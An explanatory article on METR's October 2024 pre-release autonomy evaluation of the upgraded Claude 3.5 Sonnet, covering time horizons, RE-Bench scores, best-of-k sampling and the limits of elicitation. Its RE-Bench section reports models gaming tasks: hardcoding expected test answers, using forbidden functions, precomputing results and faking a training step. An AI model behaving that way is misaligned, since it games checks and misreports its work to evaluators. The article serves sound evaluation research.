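# METR's preliminary evaluation of the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024)

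## Which model did METR test, and when?

In October 2024, Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's large language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its public release. METR measured the model's autonomy, meaning how much it could do on a computer without a person steering it. The model attempted tasks in programming, cybersecurity and related skills, as well as RE-Bench, a set of AI research-engineering problems that human experts had also attempted. METR's first graphs appeared within days of the release. The report came out on 31 January 2025, together with METR's results for OpenAI's model o1.

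METR (pronounced "meter") studies whether the developers of the most advanced AI systems are on track to lose control of them. It began as ARC Evals, a project of the Alignment Research Center, and was renamed when it became a separate nonprofit in December 2023, according to METR's *Updates*. Its founder, Beth Barnes, became head of research in April 2024. About two weeks before the Sonnet release, METR announced funding from The Audacious Project, an initiative housed at TED and METR's first institutional-scale funder.

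*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), a METR paper, names two dangers that motivate testing for autonomy: a sufficiently capable system might, by itself, develop weapons of mass destruction, or copy itself and adapt outside human control. A model that cannot sustain a long task is unlikely to do either, however much it knows. METR's tasks measure a more general ability, roughly that of doing engineering and research unaided at a professional level, rather than simulating these scenarios. METR acknowledges in *Resources*, its guide to such testing, that the link to any concrete threat is loose. Barnes has described the aim as a score that rises as models become more dangerous, and whose absolute value indicates when a developer should put protections in place.

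Many developers have committed to choosing safeguards based on what their models can do, so testing has to happen before a release to affect it. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) argues that giving outside evaluators more access lowers the chance of missing a dangerous ability and gives governments and customers more reason to trust the result. However, in January 2025, two weeks before the Sonnet report, METR published a post arguing that testing before deployment is not an adequate framework for managing AI risk, because models can be dangerous before they are released to the public.

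### Agents, scaffolds and human baselines

A language model on its own only produces text. To make it act, engineers wrap it in a program called a scaffold. The scaffold gives the model a task, the model replies with a command, and the scaffold runs the command on a real machine and returns the output to the model. The exchange continues until the model submits an answer or runs out of budget. The model and scaffold together are called an agent. In METR's tests, the agent mostly works through a command line. Each task comes with written instructions, some starting files, and code that computes the score.

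A score therefore depends on the setup as well as the model, and the same Claude model would have scored lower in a worse scaffold. Evaluators try to get a model's best performance by improving its prompts, scaffold or training, which they call elicitation. Barnes reported "a very big difference" from even a small amount of it.

A score of, say, 0.4 on a task is hard to interpret without knowing what a competent person would get, so METR pays skilled people to attempt the same tasks and records how they do. Each such attempt is called a human baseline. According to Kwa and colleagues, these people are professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of relevant experience on average. They work in the same computer environment as the agents, and METR records their screens and audio to prevent cheating. On most tasks they earn bonuses for succeeding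 and for beating other people's times. One task, which takes a person 56 minutes, is to write a script that converts data from one format to another, working out the rules from examples.

METR's human baselines mostly reflect capable people who are new to the project. When METR had outside contractors and its own staff fix real problems in one of its code repositories, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. One fix took a maintainer five minutes and a contractor 81. So the meaning of a claim that a model matches what a person does in an hour depends a good deal on how well that person knows the project.

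### Two models with one name

Anthropic did not give the upgraded model a new version number, so two models are called Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which has caused confusion. METR tested both and published a separate report on each. The reliable way to tell the models apart is by API name, the identifier programmers use to call a model through Anthropic's programming interface.

| | Original model | Upgraded model |
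|---|---|---|
| Release | 20 June 2024 | 22 October 2024 |
| API name | claude-3-5-sonnet-20240620 | claude-3-5-sonnet-20241022 |
| METR's label | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Old) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New) |
| METR's report | 30 October 2024 | 31 January 2025, with o1 |

METR's report of 30 October, in the last row, covers the June model. Its date could mislead readers, because it appeared eight days after the upgraded model went on sale. METR's *Evaluation reports* labels the model in the October entry "original", but lists the January entry only as "Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1", without specifying which Sonnet. In METR's later work, the labels "(Old)" and "(New)" help distinguish the two models, for instance in *DeepSeek-V3 Evaluation Results* (2025), which compares a Chinese model with both.

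Others used their own names for the upgraded model. The blogger Zvi called it "Claude 3.5.1" in *Claude Sonnet 3.5.1 and Haiku 3.5* and collected complaints from people who wanted a proper version number. He also quoted an Anthropic employee, Sam McAllister, who defended Anthropic's choice by saying that the API names include dates and that another decimal would have confused people just as much. The US and UK AI Safety Institutes, government bodies that jointly tested the model before its release, called it "Sonnet 3.5 (new)" in their technical report (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024).

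METR had access to the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before Anthropic released it on 22 October 2024. At the release, METR announced that it had conducted an independent pre-deployment assessment and would share its report soon. Zvi reproduced the statement at the time. In a talk posted on a page dated 24 October, *METR Updates & Research Directions*, Barnes (2024) showed graphs comparing what she called preliminary results for the new model with those of the old model and human experts. She also asked Anthropic to fix its naming schemes, which had made her graphs hard to label. The full report followed in January 2025, 101 days after the release. The results in the sections below come from Barnes's talk, METR's later reports and its published data, not from the text of the January report.

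### What Anthropic had changed

The upgrade raised some scores a lot and others barely at all. The main result in Anthropic's *Model Card Addendum*, the technical document released with the model, is on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real problems from popular open-source Python projects. The model reads, edits and runs the code until it stops on its own, and the benchmark then runs tests the model has never seen. The upgraded Sonnet solved 49.0% of the problems, compared with 33.4% for the original. On Anthropic's internal coding test, which also let the model use tools repeatedly, the score rose from 64% to 78%. On simulated airline customer service, where the model has to help a customer while following company policy, it rose from 36.0% to 46.0%.

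By contrast, the two models scored 90.4% and 90.5% in the same setting on MMLU, a broad exam of general knowledge and reasoning. MMLU scores were already close to the ceiling and could not have risen much, but scores on a graduate-level science test with plenty of room for improvement rose only from 59.4% to 65.0%. The models also share a knowledge cutoff of April 2024. Anthropic had therefore mostly improved the ability to work through a task in steps with tools, which is what METR's tests measure. Anthropic added that better scaffolding and prompting could raise the SWE-bench figure further.

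Computer use got the most attention of the model's features at launch. It lets the model look at screenshots, move a cursor, click and type. Anthropic tested it on OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday tasks in web and desktop applications. The model completed 14.9% of the tasks within the standard 15 steps and 22% with up to 50 steps and a better prompt, compared with 72.36% for people. Anthropic's release announcement, *Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku* (2024), reported a score of 7.8% for the next-best system and called the feature experimental and "at times cumbersome and error-prone".

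When asked about systems trained for desktop use, METR's Barnes called the change "maybe surprisingly unimportant", because a model capable enough to be a concern should be able to do nearly everything from the command line, and could download a vision model if it really needed to see something. Anthropic reasoned similarly in its model card that using a graphical interface did not seem necessary for developing the software engineering skills it was watching for.

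### Anthropic's safety decision

Under its published Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic commits to tightening safeguards as its models become more capable and sorts the models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). It placed both the original and upgraded Sonnet at ASL-2, the level for models in which it finds no indicators of catastrophic risk. ASL-3 requires stronger safeguards and security. Before the release, Anthropic tested the upgraded model on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, on cyberattacks, and on autonomy. It found stronger capabilities in all three areas but concluded that none of them required ASL-3 safeguards "at this time".

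Anthropic assessed autonomy indirectly, by measuring whether the model could solve software engineering tasks, such as submitting a code change that passes its tests. It treated this skill as a precursor, reasoning that a model without it would not be dangerous when acting on its own. This is a reasonable way to rule out the risk as long as scores stay low. Anthropic reported "increased proficiency" on these tasks, but in its discussion of the risk it gave neither the model's score nor the score that would have triggered ASL-3. Outside readers could see that the model had improved, but couldn't check how close it was to the threshold.

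An independent measurement of autonomy would have been useful at this point. The model card covers METR's work in one sentence, printed twice, which says that Anthropic collaborated with METR on an independent assessment. It gives no results or dates and doesn't indicate whether METR's findings played any part in the ASL decision. The release announcement names the two government institutes but not METR.

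### The terms of access

METR does not take money from AI companies for its evaluations, but it does accept free use of their models. It describes both Sonnet reports as partnerships with the developer and states that it accepts no compensation for the work. In *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes*, Barnes acknowledged that free access creates a conflicting incentive. Companies provide it for evaluations, and several also provide it for METR's other research, so METR could lose that access if its relationship with a company worsened. In the same post, she was open to donations from individual employees of AI companies, within limits. METR's policy as of November 2026 is stricter and rules out donations from employees of frontier AI companies.

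In October 2024, METR had little power to act on a worrying result. When an audience member asked Barnes what she would do if a model reached a frightening score, she described METR's relationship with the companies as "you are under NDA, you get some model access" (an NDA is a non-disclosure agreement), with no authority to warn people about a problem. She said some government agencies increasingly had that authority and METR could alert people with a legal right to know, but mostly it would run more tests to check what the score meant. She also asked her listeners not to assume that METR had the matter covered, saying that it was short of talent and that the companies "aren't always that compliant".

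METR had already tried to correct the same impression earlier in 2024. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* said that METR had tested GPT-4 and an earlier Claude before their release but had not audited them. The tests were informal pilots under NDA. METR had no right or responsibility to share its findings with outsiders, nobody had formally agreed that the findings would inform the release decision, and METR lacked the access for a proper evaluation. It nevertheless lists a public report on GPT-4 and Claude dated 17 March 2023, before its report on the upgraded Sonnet.

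METR's access to the upgraded Sonnet was fairly good by the standards of the field. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that outside evaluators still depend on the developer's discretion, often can only send prompts and read replies, and rarely get even that access more than a few weeks before launch. The paper counts METR's pilots with companies among the deeper examples. Anthropic's arrangement with METR in October 2024 was voluntary, but developers have since lost some of their discretion. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI now includes third-party evaluation, and that an Illinois law, SB 315, requires large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance with its rules.

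## How did the model do on general autonomy tasks?

The upgraded Sonnet scored higher than the original on METR's general autonomy suite, a set of automatically scored tasks in programming, cybersecurity, AI research and self-replication skills. It also scored higher than OpenAI's GPT-4o and two models METR tested in early 2025, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4.5. According to METR's later data, it had about a 50% chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person 20 minutes. The 20-minute figure depends heavily on which tasks METR chose, whom it timed, and how it converted scores into minutes.

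### The tasks and the people METR timed

In autumn 2024 the suite had 77 tasks. METR then dropped one because of a scoring error and added the seven RE-Bench problems for its report on DeepSeek-V3, bringing the total to 83. METR explains in that report that the 76 older tasks belong to 30 families, each a group of tasks with a similar setup and scoring system. For instance, a family on attacking websites might have one task that involves inserting database commands into a web form and another that involves planting a malicious script in a page.

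A model can't solve any of these tasks in a single reply. The tasks take people between 5 minutes and 8 hours, though few take more than 4. HCAST, a METR collection of similar tasks that Kwa and colleagues used, includes a nine-minute task to find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation. It also includes an eight-hour task to make a tool for testing trades on past data run 30 times faster by writing custom code for a graphics processor.

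METR designed all the tasks to be easier than real cybercrime, self-replication or automated AI research. Failing the tasks is therefore a good sign that a model lacks these dangerous abilities, but passing doesn't show that it has them. METR keeps most of the tasks private so that they don't end up in training data.

Each task's scoring code returns a number between 0 and 1. In the DeepSeek-V3 report, METR counted a score of 0.8 or more as a success, but acknowledged that this threshold was too high for some tasks and too low for others. Kwa and colleagues later set a separate threshold for each task, based on human performance. Under either rule, a model that completes most of a task but scores below the threshold gets no credit.

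Most of the human baseliners had to pass a moderately hard test in software engineering, AI research or cybersecurity, and then attempted tasks only in that field. Their one advantage over the agents was a web browser, which they could use to fill gaps in their knowledge. METR did not let them use language models or download files and tools onto the test machine.

The resulting times are rough because METR had only a few attempts per task and people's times varied substantially. Twelve tasks needed expertise that none of the baseliners had. METR used times from less rigorous test runs for three of those tasks and estimated times for the other nine by examining the tasks.

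### Two ways of turning scores into minutes

In its October 2024 report on the original Sonnet, METR looked for the time limit at which people finish the same share of tasks as the model. The original Sonnet solved about 40% of the tasks, which is the share people finish within 35 minutes.

From February 2025 METR looked instead at how a model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. It fits an S-shaped logistic curve to the model's successes and failures, then reads off the task length at which the curve passes through 50%. This length is the model's 50% time horizon. Kwa and colleagues write the curve as

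p = σ((log h − log t) · β)

where p is the chance of success, t is the time people take on the task, h is the model's horizon and β sets how steeply the curve drops. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x) turns any number into a probability. If a task is exactly as long as the horizon, the logarithms cancel and p is 50%. The fit finds the best h and β for each model. METR also gives tasks from large families less weight, so that a family of four counts as two tasks.

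Suppose a hypothetical model has a horizon of 30 minutes and a β of 0.6, with task length on a base-2 logarithmic scale, so that one unit is one doubling. A two-hour task is two doublings longer than the horizon, so the model's chance of success is σ(−2 × 0.6) = σ(−1.2), or about 23%. An eight-hour task is four doublings longer than the horizon, and the chance falls to about 8%.

The same curve gives the task length at which the model succeeds 80% of the time. σ(x) reaches 0.8 when x is about 1.39, and 1.39 divided by 0.6 is 2.3 doublings. Going 2.3 doublings down from 30 minutes gives about 6 minutes, so a model with a half-hour horizon still fails about one in five 6-minute tasks. Kwa and colleagues found a similar ratio in real models, whose 80% horizons were roughly a fifth of their 50% horizons. In the DeepSeek-V3 report, no model had an 80% horizon above 20 minutes.

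A model's 50% success rate is an average across tasks, and its chance of success on any one task can be much higher or lower. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which publishes its current estimates, gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon is about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeds on about a third, always fails on another third, and has mixed results on the rest. The horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not the time an agent spends working. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

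Figures from METR's two methods cannot be mixed, because the methods can give different results for the same model. Suppose the invented model faces ten tasks, two that take people 10 minutes and eight that take them two hours. On average it will solve 1.4 of the short tasks and 1.9 of the long ones, 3.3 in all. People given an hour per task finish only the two short ones, so they need two hours per task to match the model. Comparing totals therefore gives a figure of two hours, while the logistic curve gives 30 minutes.

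The logistic figure for the same model also changes when the tasks change. METR's October report put the original Sonnet at 35 minutes. In early 2025 METR rated it on par with DeepSeek-V3, which had a logistic horizon of slightly over 30 minutes. Epoch AI's *Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024)*, a page that compares the two Sonnets across many benchmarks, now lists the original at 11 minutes and 24 seconds.

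### Where the upgraded Sonnet stood

Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* lists a horizon of 20 minutes and 31 seconds for the upgraded Sonnet, nearly twice the original's. Epoch, a research group that tracks AI progress, says it takes these numbers directly from METR's analysis, but it gives no error range. Kwa and colleagues put OpenAI's o1 at 39 minutes and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's successor to the upgraded model, at 59 minutes.

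These figures probably come from different versions of the suite. METR calls its March 2025 series Time Horizon 1.0 and the current one, which has more tasks, Time Horizon 1.1. The paper's 39 and 59 minutes are from 1.0. Epoch's figure for the upgraded Sonnet is most likely from 1.1, because Epoch's list includes models from 2026, which only 1.1 covers. It is reasonable to conclude that the upgraded Sonnet trailed both models, but not that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon was exactly three times as long.

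The evidence that the upgraded Sonnet improved on the original is stronger than the evidence for either model's exact time horizon. Kwa and colleagues note that errors in the horizon estimates are highly correlated between models because all the models attempt the same tasks. For example, if METR happened to pick 20-minute tasks that are unusually easy for AI, every model's estimated horizon would go up.

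The estimates in minutes could be quite inaccurate. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, ErnestScribbler (2026) tested how much they depend on the human timings. METR's times come only from successful attempts, which for HCAST meant 286 out of about 460. If many people fail at a task, the average time of those who finished makes it look easier than it is. Accounting for the failures raises models' horizons by 28 to 47%, which would move the upgraded Sonnet's from 20 minutes to between 26 and 30. The error could be larger if METR's baseliners were, as a group, unusually fast or slow. If they differed from the norm by as much as individuals typically differ from each other, every horizon would shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and the upgraded Sonnet's could be anywhere from 9 to 47 minutes.

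A near-doubling at this length also may not mean much. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to estimate how a task's difficulty for AI changes with the time it takes a person, rather than assuming that difficulty rises in proportion to the logarithm of that time. They found that difficulty barely rises between about 2 and 30 minutes, so a task that takes a person 25 minutes is hardly more difficult for a model than one that takes 3. Both Sonnets' horizons lie in this range. Going from 11 to 20 minutes therefore required a smaller gain in ability than going from, say, one hour to two, and small changes in a model's success rate can move its horizon a lot.

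Despite its short time horizon, the upgraded Sonnet occasionally finished much longer tasks. Kwa and colleagues report that it and o1 both completed some that take people more than four hours. To find out why newer models do better, they had contractors read transcripts of agents at work, and found that newer models used tools more skilfully and were much better at adapting after a mistake. In a separate sample of failed attempts, a late-2023 version of GPT-4 got stuck repeating an action that didn't work in 12 of 31 cases, compared with 2 of 32 for o1. Half of o1's failures came from giving up early or submitting an answer without checking it. These counts are for OpenAI's models, so they show the general direction of progress rather than how the upgraded Sonnet behaved.

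### Five real problems from METR's own code

Unlike most paid work, METR's tasks are self-contained by design, so that a newcomer can do them from the instructions. To see how much this difference matters, Kwa and colleagues gave the upgraded Sonnet, GPT-4o and o1 the five issues from METR's own code on which contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers. The models had not seen these issues in training.

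The contractors' and maintainers' times give very different estimates of how long each task is. To help choose between them, Kwa and colleagues used the curves they had fitted on the main suite to check which set of times predicted the models' results. The models did worse than the maintainers' times would suggest, but about as well as expected from the contractors' times.

Five issues is a small sample, but the explanation is plausible. A maintainer remembers similar bugs, knows where to look in the code, and knows whether the organization wants a quick patch or a thorough fix. A contractor and the model both have to work this out. If the ratio from these five issues held generally, the upgraded Sonnet's 20 minutes would equal one to four minutes of a maintainer's time.

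The suite's tasks are also less messy than ordinary work. Kwa and colleagues scored their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as unclear goals, scarce resources, or having to coordinate with others in real time. The average task had 3.2 of the 16 and none had more than 8, while writing a good research paper would have between 9 and 15. On HCAST tasks, each additional kind of messiness lowered the models' success rate by about 8 percentage points from what the task's length predicted. The upgraded Sonnet would probably have had a shorter horizon on a more typical sample of work. However, success rates had risen about as fast on the messier tasks as on the cleaner ones, so the suite is a better guide to how fast models are improving than to how well they can do ordinary work.

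### Time horizons since then

METR has since measured far longer time horizons. The longest in Epoch's list is 17 hours and 25 minutes, about 50 times the upgraded Sonnet's. That increase is between five and six doublings, which would have taken more than three years at the pace Kwa and colleagues measured for 2019 to 2025, one doubling every 212 days.

The top figures are also much less certain. Cotra, who works at METR, wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that she did not take its estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 literally. The suite has few very long tasks, and for many of those the human completion times were guessed rather than measured. The table shows how the error ranges have widened.

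| Model | 50% time horizon | Error range | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded) | 20 minutes 31 seconds | not given | Epoch AI |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025) | 2 hours 42 minutes | 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes | METR |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours | Cotra |

METR enlarged the suite in January 2026 but acknowledged in its announcement that the new version still had relatively few tasks that the latest models could not do (METR, 2026). On 8 May, it added a result for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. A month later, METR (2026) reported testing Claude Mythos 5 before its release on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model METR had tried could solve, and METR could not put an upper limit on its abilities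 from these tasks alone. METR still judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, partly because it sometimes misread subtle instructions and, on a more open-ended task, chose poor measures of success.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) is METR's next update, published on 20 November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds more open-ended tasks, as well as tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models remained weaker at judgment than at coding. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of them useful.

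## How did it compare with human experts at AI research engineering?

METR compared the upgraded Sonnet with human experts on RE-Bench, its set of AI research-engineering problems, and the result depended on how METR divided the model's eight hours. In one continuous eight-hour attempt, the model did about as well as the original Sonnet, which stopped improving while people kept improving. It scored much higher when METR split the eight hours into 16 half-hour attempts and counted only the best. How much weight the higher score deserves depends on how often real research allows that kind of retrying.

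### The tasks and their scores

RE-Bench has seven tasks, each designed to take an expert about eight hours. In each, the agent has to improve a measure of performance, such as how fast a program runs or how well a model predicts text. One task is to write fast graphics-processor (GPU) code for computing running totals.

The agent starts with a solution that works poorly and a machine to run experiments on. It can run the scoring code to check its current score and look back at earlier ones, which it can't do in the rest of the general autonomy suite.

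Since the tasks measure different things, METR puts the results on a common scale:

normalized score = (result − starting result) / (reference result − starting result)

The starting solution gets 0. A score of 1 means matching a reference solution, which an expert wrote over much longer than eight hours.

In her October 2024 talk, Barnes gave the example of building a model that fills in hidden words in a text (a masked language model) without division or exponentiation. Standard designs need both because their attention mechanism, which sets how much each word influences the others, exponentiates a set of numbers and divides each result by the total. Barnes said METR adds twists like this so that a model can't succeed by reproducing a standard tutorial from memory.

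METR's *RE-Bench* code repository gives the raw score for this task as log(loss − 1.5), where the loss measures how badly the model predicts text, so lower is better. The starting solution has a loss of 7.64 and a raw score of 1.81. The reference solution has a raw score of 1.13, which corresponds to a loss of about 4.6. A loss of 7.64 is roughly equivalent to guessing each word from 2,100 equally likely options, and a loss of 4.6 to guessing from 100. An agent that reduced the loss to 5.5 would have a raw score of 1.39 and a normalized score of (1.39 − 1.81) / (1.13 − 1.81), or about 0.62.

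### The human experts

That would be close to a typical expert's result across the tasks. METR collected 71 eight-hour attempts by 61 people with professional machine-learning experience, and the average score was 0.64. It recruited these people from its staff's professional networks, applicants for its own research jobs, and graduate students, and gave them tasks in their own areas. Earlier accounts are based on fewer attempts; Barnes's talk, for instance, cited 44 days of expert work.

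Unlike the people METR timed on the general autonomy suite, the experts could use language models, so RE-Bench compares an agent working alone with people who may have had AI help. METR also asked the experts to reach a good score within two hours and the best score they could within eight. It acknowledges that pursuing both goals may have hurt their results at both points, so they might have scored above 0.64 if they had focused only on the final score.

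None of these attempts lasted longer than eight hours, so METR estimates what a person could do in 16 hours by taking the better of two experts' eight-hour results, and in 32 hours by taking the best of four. But someone with 16 hours could build on their first eight hours of work instead of starting again, so the human scores beyond eight hours may be too low.

### One long attempt or many short ones

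Barnes showed two graphs of scores over time. She said she would use the first to make her audience "as non-scared as possible". It compared the original Sonnet with some of the better experts. The experts took a while to get started but reached much higher scores, and looked likely to keep improving with more time. The model's scores levelled off, and more hours and GPU time barely helped.

The second graph, which Barnes would use to scare people, differed from the first partly because it showed the upgraded Sonnet, but more because the agent used its eight hours differently. METR ran separate 30-minute attempts, each with 30 minutes of GPU time, and took the best result. This raised scores a lot, and raised the upgraded Sonnet's more than the original's. Without it, the two models scored similarly.

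Barnes suspected that models get confused or start repeating themselves during a long run. Once a model makes a mistake, the mistake becomes part of the text it is working from, which makes further confusion more likely. A new attempt starts without the earlier text.

The *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card*, Anthropic's technical document for the upgraded model's successor, describes a clear case of this from one of the company's tests. The model had to speed up a program that trains a neural network, and made it seven times faster, compared with four times for the human solution. It then kept going and broke some of the calculations. It wrote the expected test answers into the program instead of returning to the version that worked. Its final program took about 82 seconds per step, compared with about 20 seconds at the start.

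Counting the best of several attempts, or best-of-k, can turn an occasional success into a likely one. If a model reaches some result in a fraction p of its attempts, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts reaches it is

1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose p, the chance that a half-hour attempt succeeds, is 10%. The chance that at least one attempt succeeds is 19% in one hour, which allows two attempts, and 1 − 0.9^16, or about 81%, in eight hours, which allow 16.

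The method also favours models whose results vary. A model that always scores 0.1 has the same average as one that scores 1 in a tenth of its attempts and 0 in the rest. Over 16 attempts, however, the first model's best score is 0.1, while the second's averages 0.81. A difference in variability could explain why the two Sonnets looked similar in single runs and further apart under best-of-k, though Barnes did not offer a reason.

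Barnes also showed results for o1-preview, an early version of OpenAI's o1. It levelled off in single runs too, even though it was trained to reason at length before answering. She guessed that o1 was not a very good agent, because it mostly tried to do things in one step rather than running an experiment and changing its plan. When METR kept adding half-hour attempts, the best score kept rising in a straight line. However, each added attempt increased the total GPU time, whereas the comparison of the two Sonnets divided up a fixed eight hours.

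### Is it fair to count only the best attempt?

Best-of-k only works if there is a reliable score for choosing the best attempt and the task is easy to restart. RE-Bench tasks meet both conditions, but much real work does not. Barnes raised this objection herself, saying that best-of-k could be called cheating because most tasks have no clear measure of success and are hard to restart. She gave the example of a research organization that hands all its work over to models. If one model makes a mistake and doesn't detect it, the mistake can ruin everything else, and the organization can't start over.

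Her reply applies only to tasks that have a clear score and are easy to restart. On those, she expected further training to bring single runs up to the best-of-k level. Developers could have a model make many attempts, keep the best, train the model to produce more like them, and repeat, a method known as expert iteration. If she is right, a model's best-of-k score today predicts what a later model will score in one attempt. Barnes said she didn't know what fraction of real tasks are like this.

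She thought the answer also depended on the danger being assessed. An agent trying to gain resources while people try to stop it would have to be very reliable, because one failed attempt could end the whole effort. Speeding up AI research might require less reliability, since people could set up the work so that models can fail often without doing much harm. Best-of-k therefore seems a reasonable measure for work such as making code run faster. It is much less informative about choosing which research question to pursue, because that choice has no score to check.

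Keeping the highest score can also mean keeping a run that cheated. METR has noticed models occasionally using forbidden functions, or storing results in advance so that their code appears to run faster. One such run out of 16 can set the final score, so METR reads some of the runs by hand. Barnes described a model that skipped the "unnecessary" step of training and instead slightly altered the model's weights to simulate it. This matched the reference model's performance very efficiently.

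METR judged best-of-k clearly unfair for one of the seven tasks. In that task, the agent has to predict which combination of model size and number of training steps will work best for a training run of 5 × 10^17 operations, but it can only experiment with runs up to one-fiftieth that size. A researcher would look for a trend in the small runs and extrapolate. METR found that models often did well by getting lucky with the numbers they picked, and would not have thought to try different ones. With 16 attempts, best-of-k keeps the luckiest of 16 guesses, whereas a researcher planning an expensive training run has to commit to one. METR left this task out of its RE-Bench comparisons for the DeepSeek models.

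### How it compared with other models

In those comparisons, DeepSeek-V3 did substantially worse than both Sonnets and o1. With eight hours per task, METR rated it level with a 24th-percentile expert, who did better than about a quarter of the experts. The upgraded Sonnet must have ranked higher. METR's *DeepSeek-R1 Evaluation Results* (2025) places DeepSeek-R1, a version trained to reason before answering, at only the 28th percentile with 16 hours per task, and far below the upgraded Sonnet and o1. Both DeepSeek models needed about 16 hours to match what o1 did in one hour.

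Gaps this large probably reflect real differences in ability, but smaller ones might not, because METR used different setups for different models. The Claude models ran in a variant of a scaffold called Flock, and the DeepSeek models ran in AIDE. METR gave o1 two hours per attempt, so it had four attempts in eight hours, while DeepSeek-V3 had 16. The runs also had a time limit, so a model on slower servers would get less done. METR ran most models at least four times on each task, but ran the original Sonnet only twice on one of them, which makes the comparison between the two Sonnets a little less certain.

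Anthropic ran its own RE-Bench tests when it released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025. It used modified versions of four tasks, including the masked language model task, and reported an average score of 0.2386, which it called well below human performance. The gain over the upgraded 3.5 Sonnet was very small and within the noise. Anthropic warned that, because of infrastructure differences, its scores are not directly comparable with METR's, such as the experts' 0.64.

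METR published its own report on Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 4 April 2025. According to an AI-written news summary, PulseAugur's *METR finds Claude 3.7 Sonnet shows strong AI R&D capabilities*, METR found that the model performed comparably to human experts on some RE-Bench tasks, given enough time. If METR again counted the best of many attempts, this is compatible with Anthropic's much lower average.

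### How often a single run matched the experts

METR's later time-horizon work makes a stricter comparison by scoring each run as a pass or a fail. Kwa and colleagues set the pass mark for each RE-Bench task at the average score of people who worked on it for seven to nine hours. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench* page gives each model's pass rate across all seven tasks, calculated from METR's published run logs.

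| Model | Share of logged runs that passed |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.4% |
| o1 | 6.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (original) | 7.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded) | 9.2% |
| GPT-5 | 38.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 62.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.4% |

The upgraded Sonnet matched the average expert in fewer than one run in ten. Its lead over the original and o1 means very little, since the three percentages are consistent with 7, 6 and 5 passes out of 76 runs. If so, one more success would have tied the original with the upgraded version. This fits Barnes's remark that the two Sonnets were close without best-of-k.

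Pass/fail scoring also hides partial progress. Kwa and colleagues note that this particularly affects hard tasks such as RE-Bench, where models at the time made some progress but usually stayed below the human level. DeepSeek-V3 never passed, yet METR had rated its best-of-k results above those of about a quarter of the experts. The pass mark is the experts' average score, so many of the experts would have failed too.

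The setups also differed here, because Kwa and colleagues ran most models in METR's basic scaffold but used a slightly different one for o1, which had trouble using tools and responding to feedback. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed less often than either of its predecessors, even though it had a much longer time horizon across METR's tasks as a whole. There were so few passes that the difference could be due to chance or the setup, and it is only weak evidence that the newer model was worse at research engineering.

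The rise since then is far too large to explain that way. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, passed in nearly every run. On tasks with a clear score, single runs have improved as Barnes expected, and a current model no longer needs 16 attempts to match an average expert's day of work.

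## Could METR rule out stronger abilities?

METR could not rule out that the upgraded Sonnet was more capable than it appeared in testing. Each score came from one setup, and a better setup might have raised it. METR could only argue that the model was too far below a worrying level of ability for better prompts or scaffolds to bring it there. That argument was fairly convincing for long projects that a model would have to carry out alone, but less so for AI research.

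### Lower and upper bounds

When an agent completes a task without cheating, the model can do that task. When an agent fails, the model may lack the ability, but the instructions may also have confused it, or the scaffold may have handled its commands badly. A score is therefore a lower bound on the model's ability. To conclude that a model is too weak to be dangerous, a developer needs an upper bound, a level the model won't exceed however skilfully people use it. Testing prompts and scaffolds can't establish one, because there are far too many to try.

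Testers can get closer to an upper bound on a model's abilities if they have an advantage over its later users. A developer might give them a version that doesn't refuse dangerous requests, or let them fine-tune the model (train it further on examples of the task). If the model still fails, ordinary users probably won't get it to succeed either. OpenAI gave experts a version without refusals in some early tests of biological risk, but developers rarely give testers such a large advantage, for practical and economic reasons.

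Users can also spend more on each task than the testers did. Kwa and colleagues found that more than 80% of their agents' successful runs cost less than a tenth of what it would have cost to pay a software engineer about $144 an hour for the same work. A user could pay for several more attempts and still save money.

### How much work METR put into each model

Kwa and colleagues call their results "a reasonable lower bound" because they put limited effort into elicitation. They did the most work on o1 and the original Sonnet, about two to three engineer-weeks each. For the upgraded Sonnet and the other models, they reused existing scaffolds with minor changes at most.

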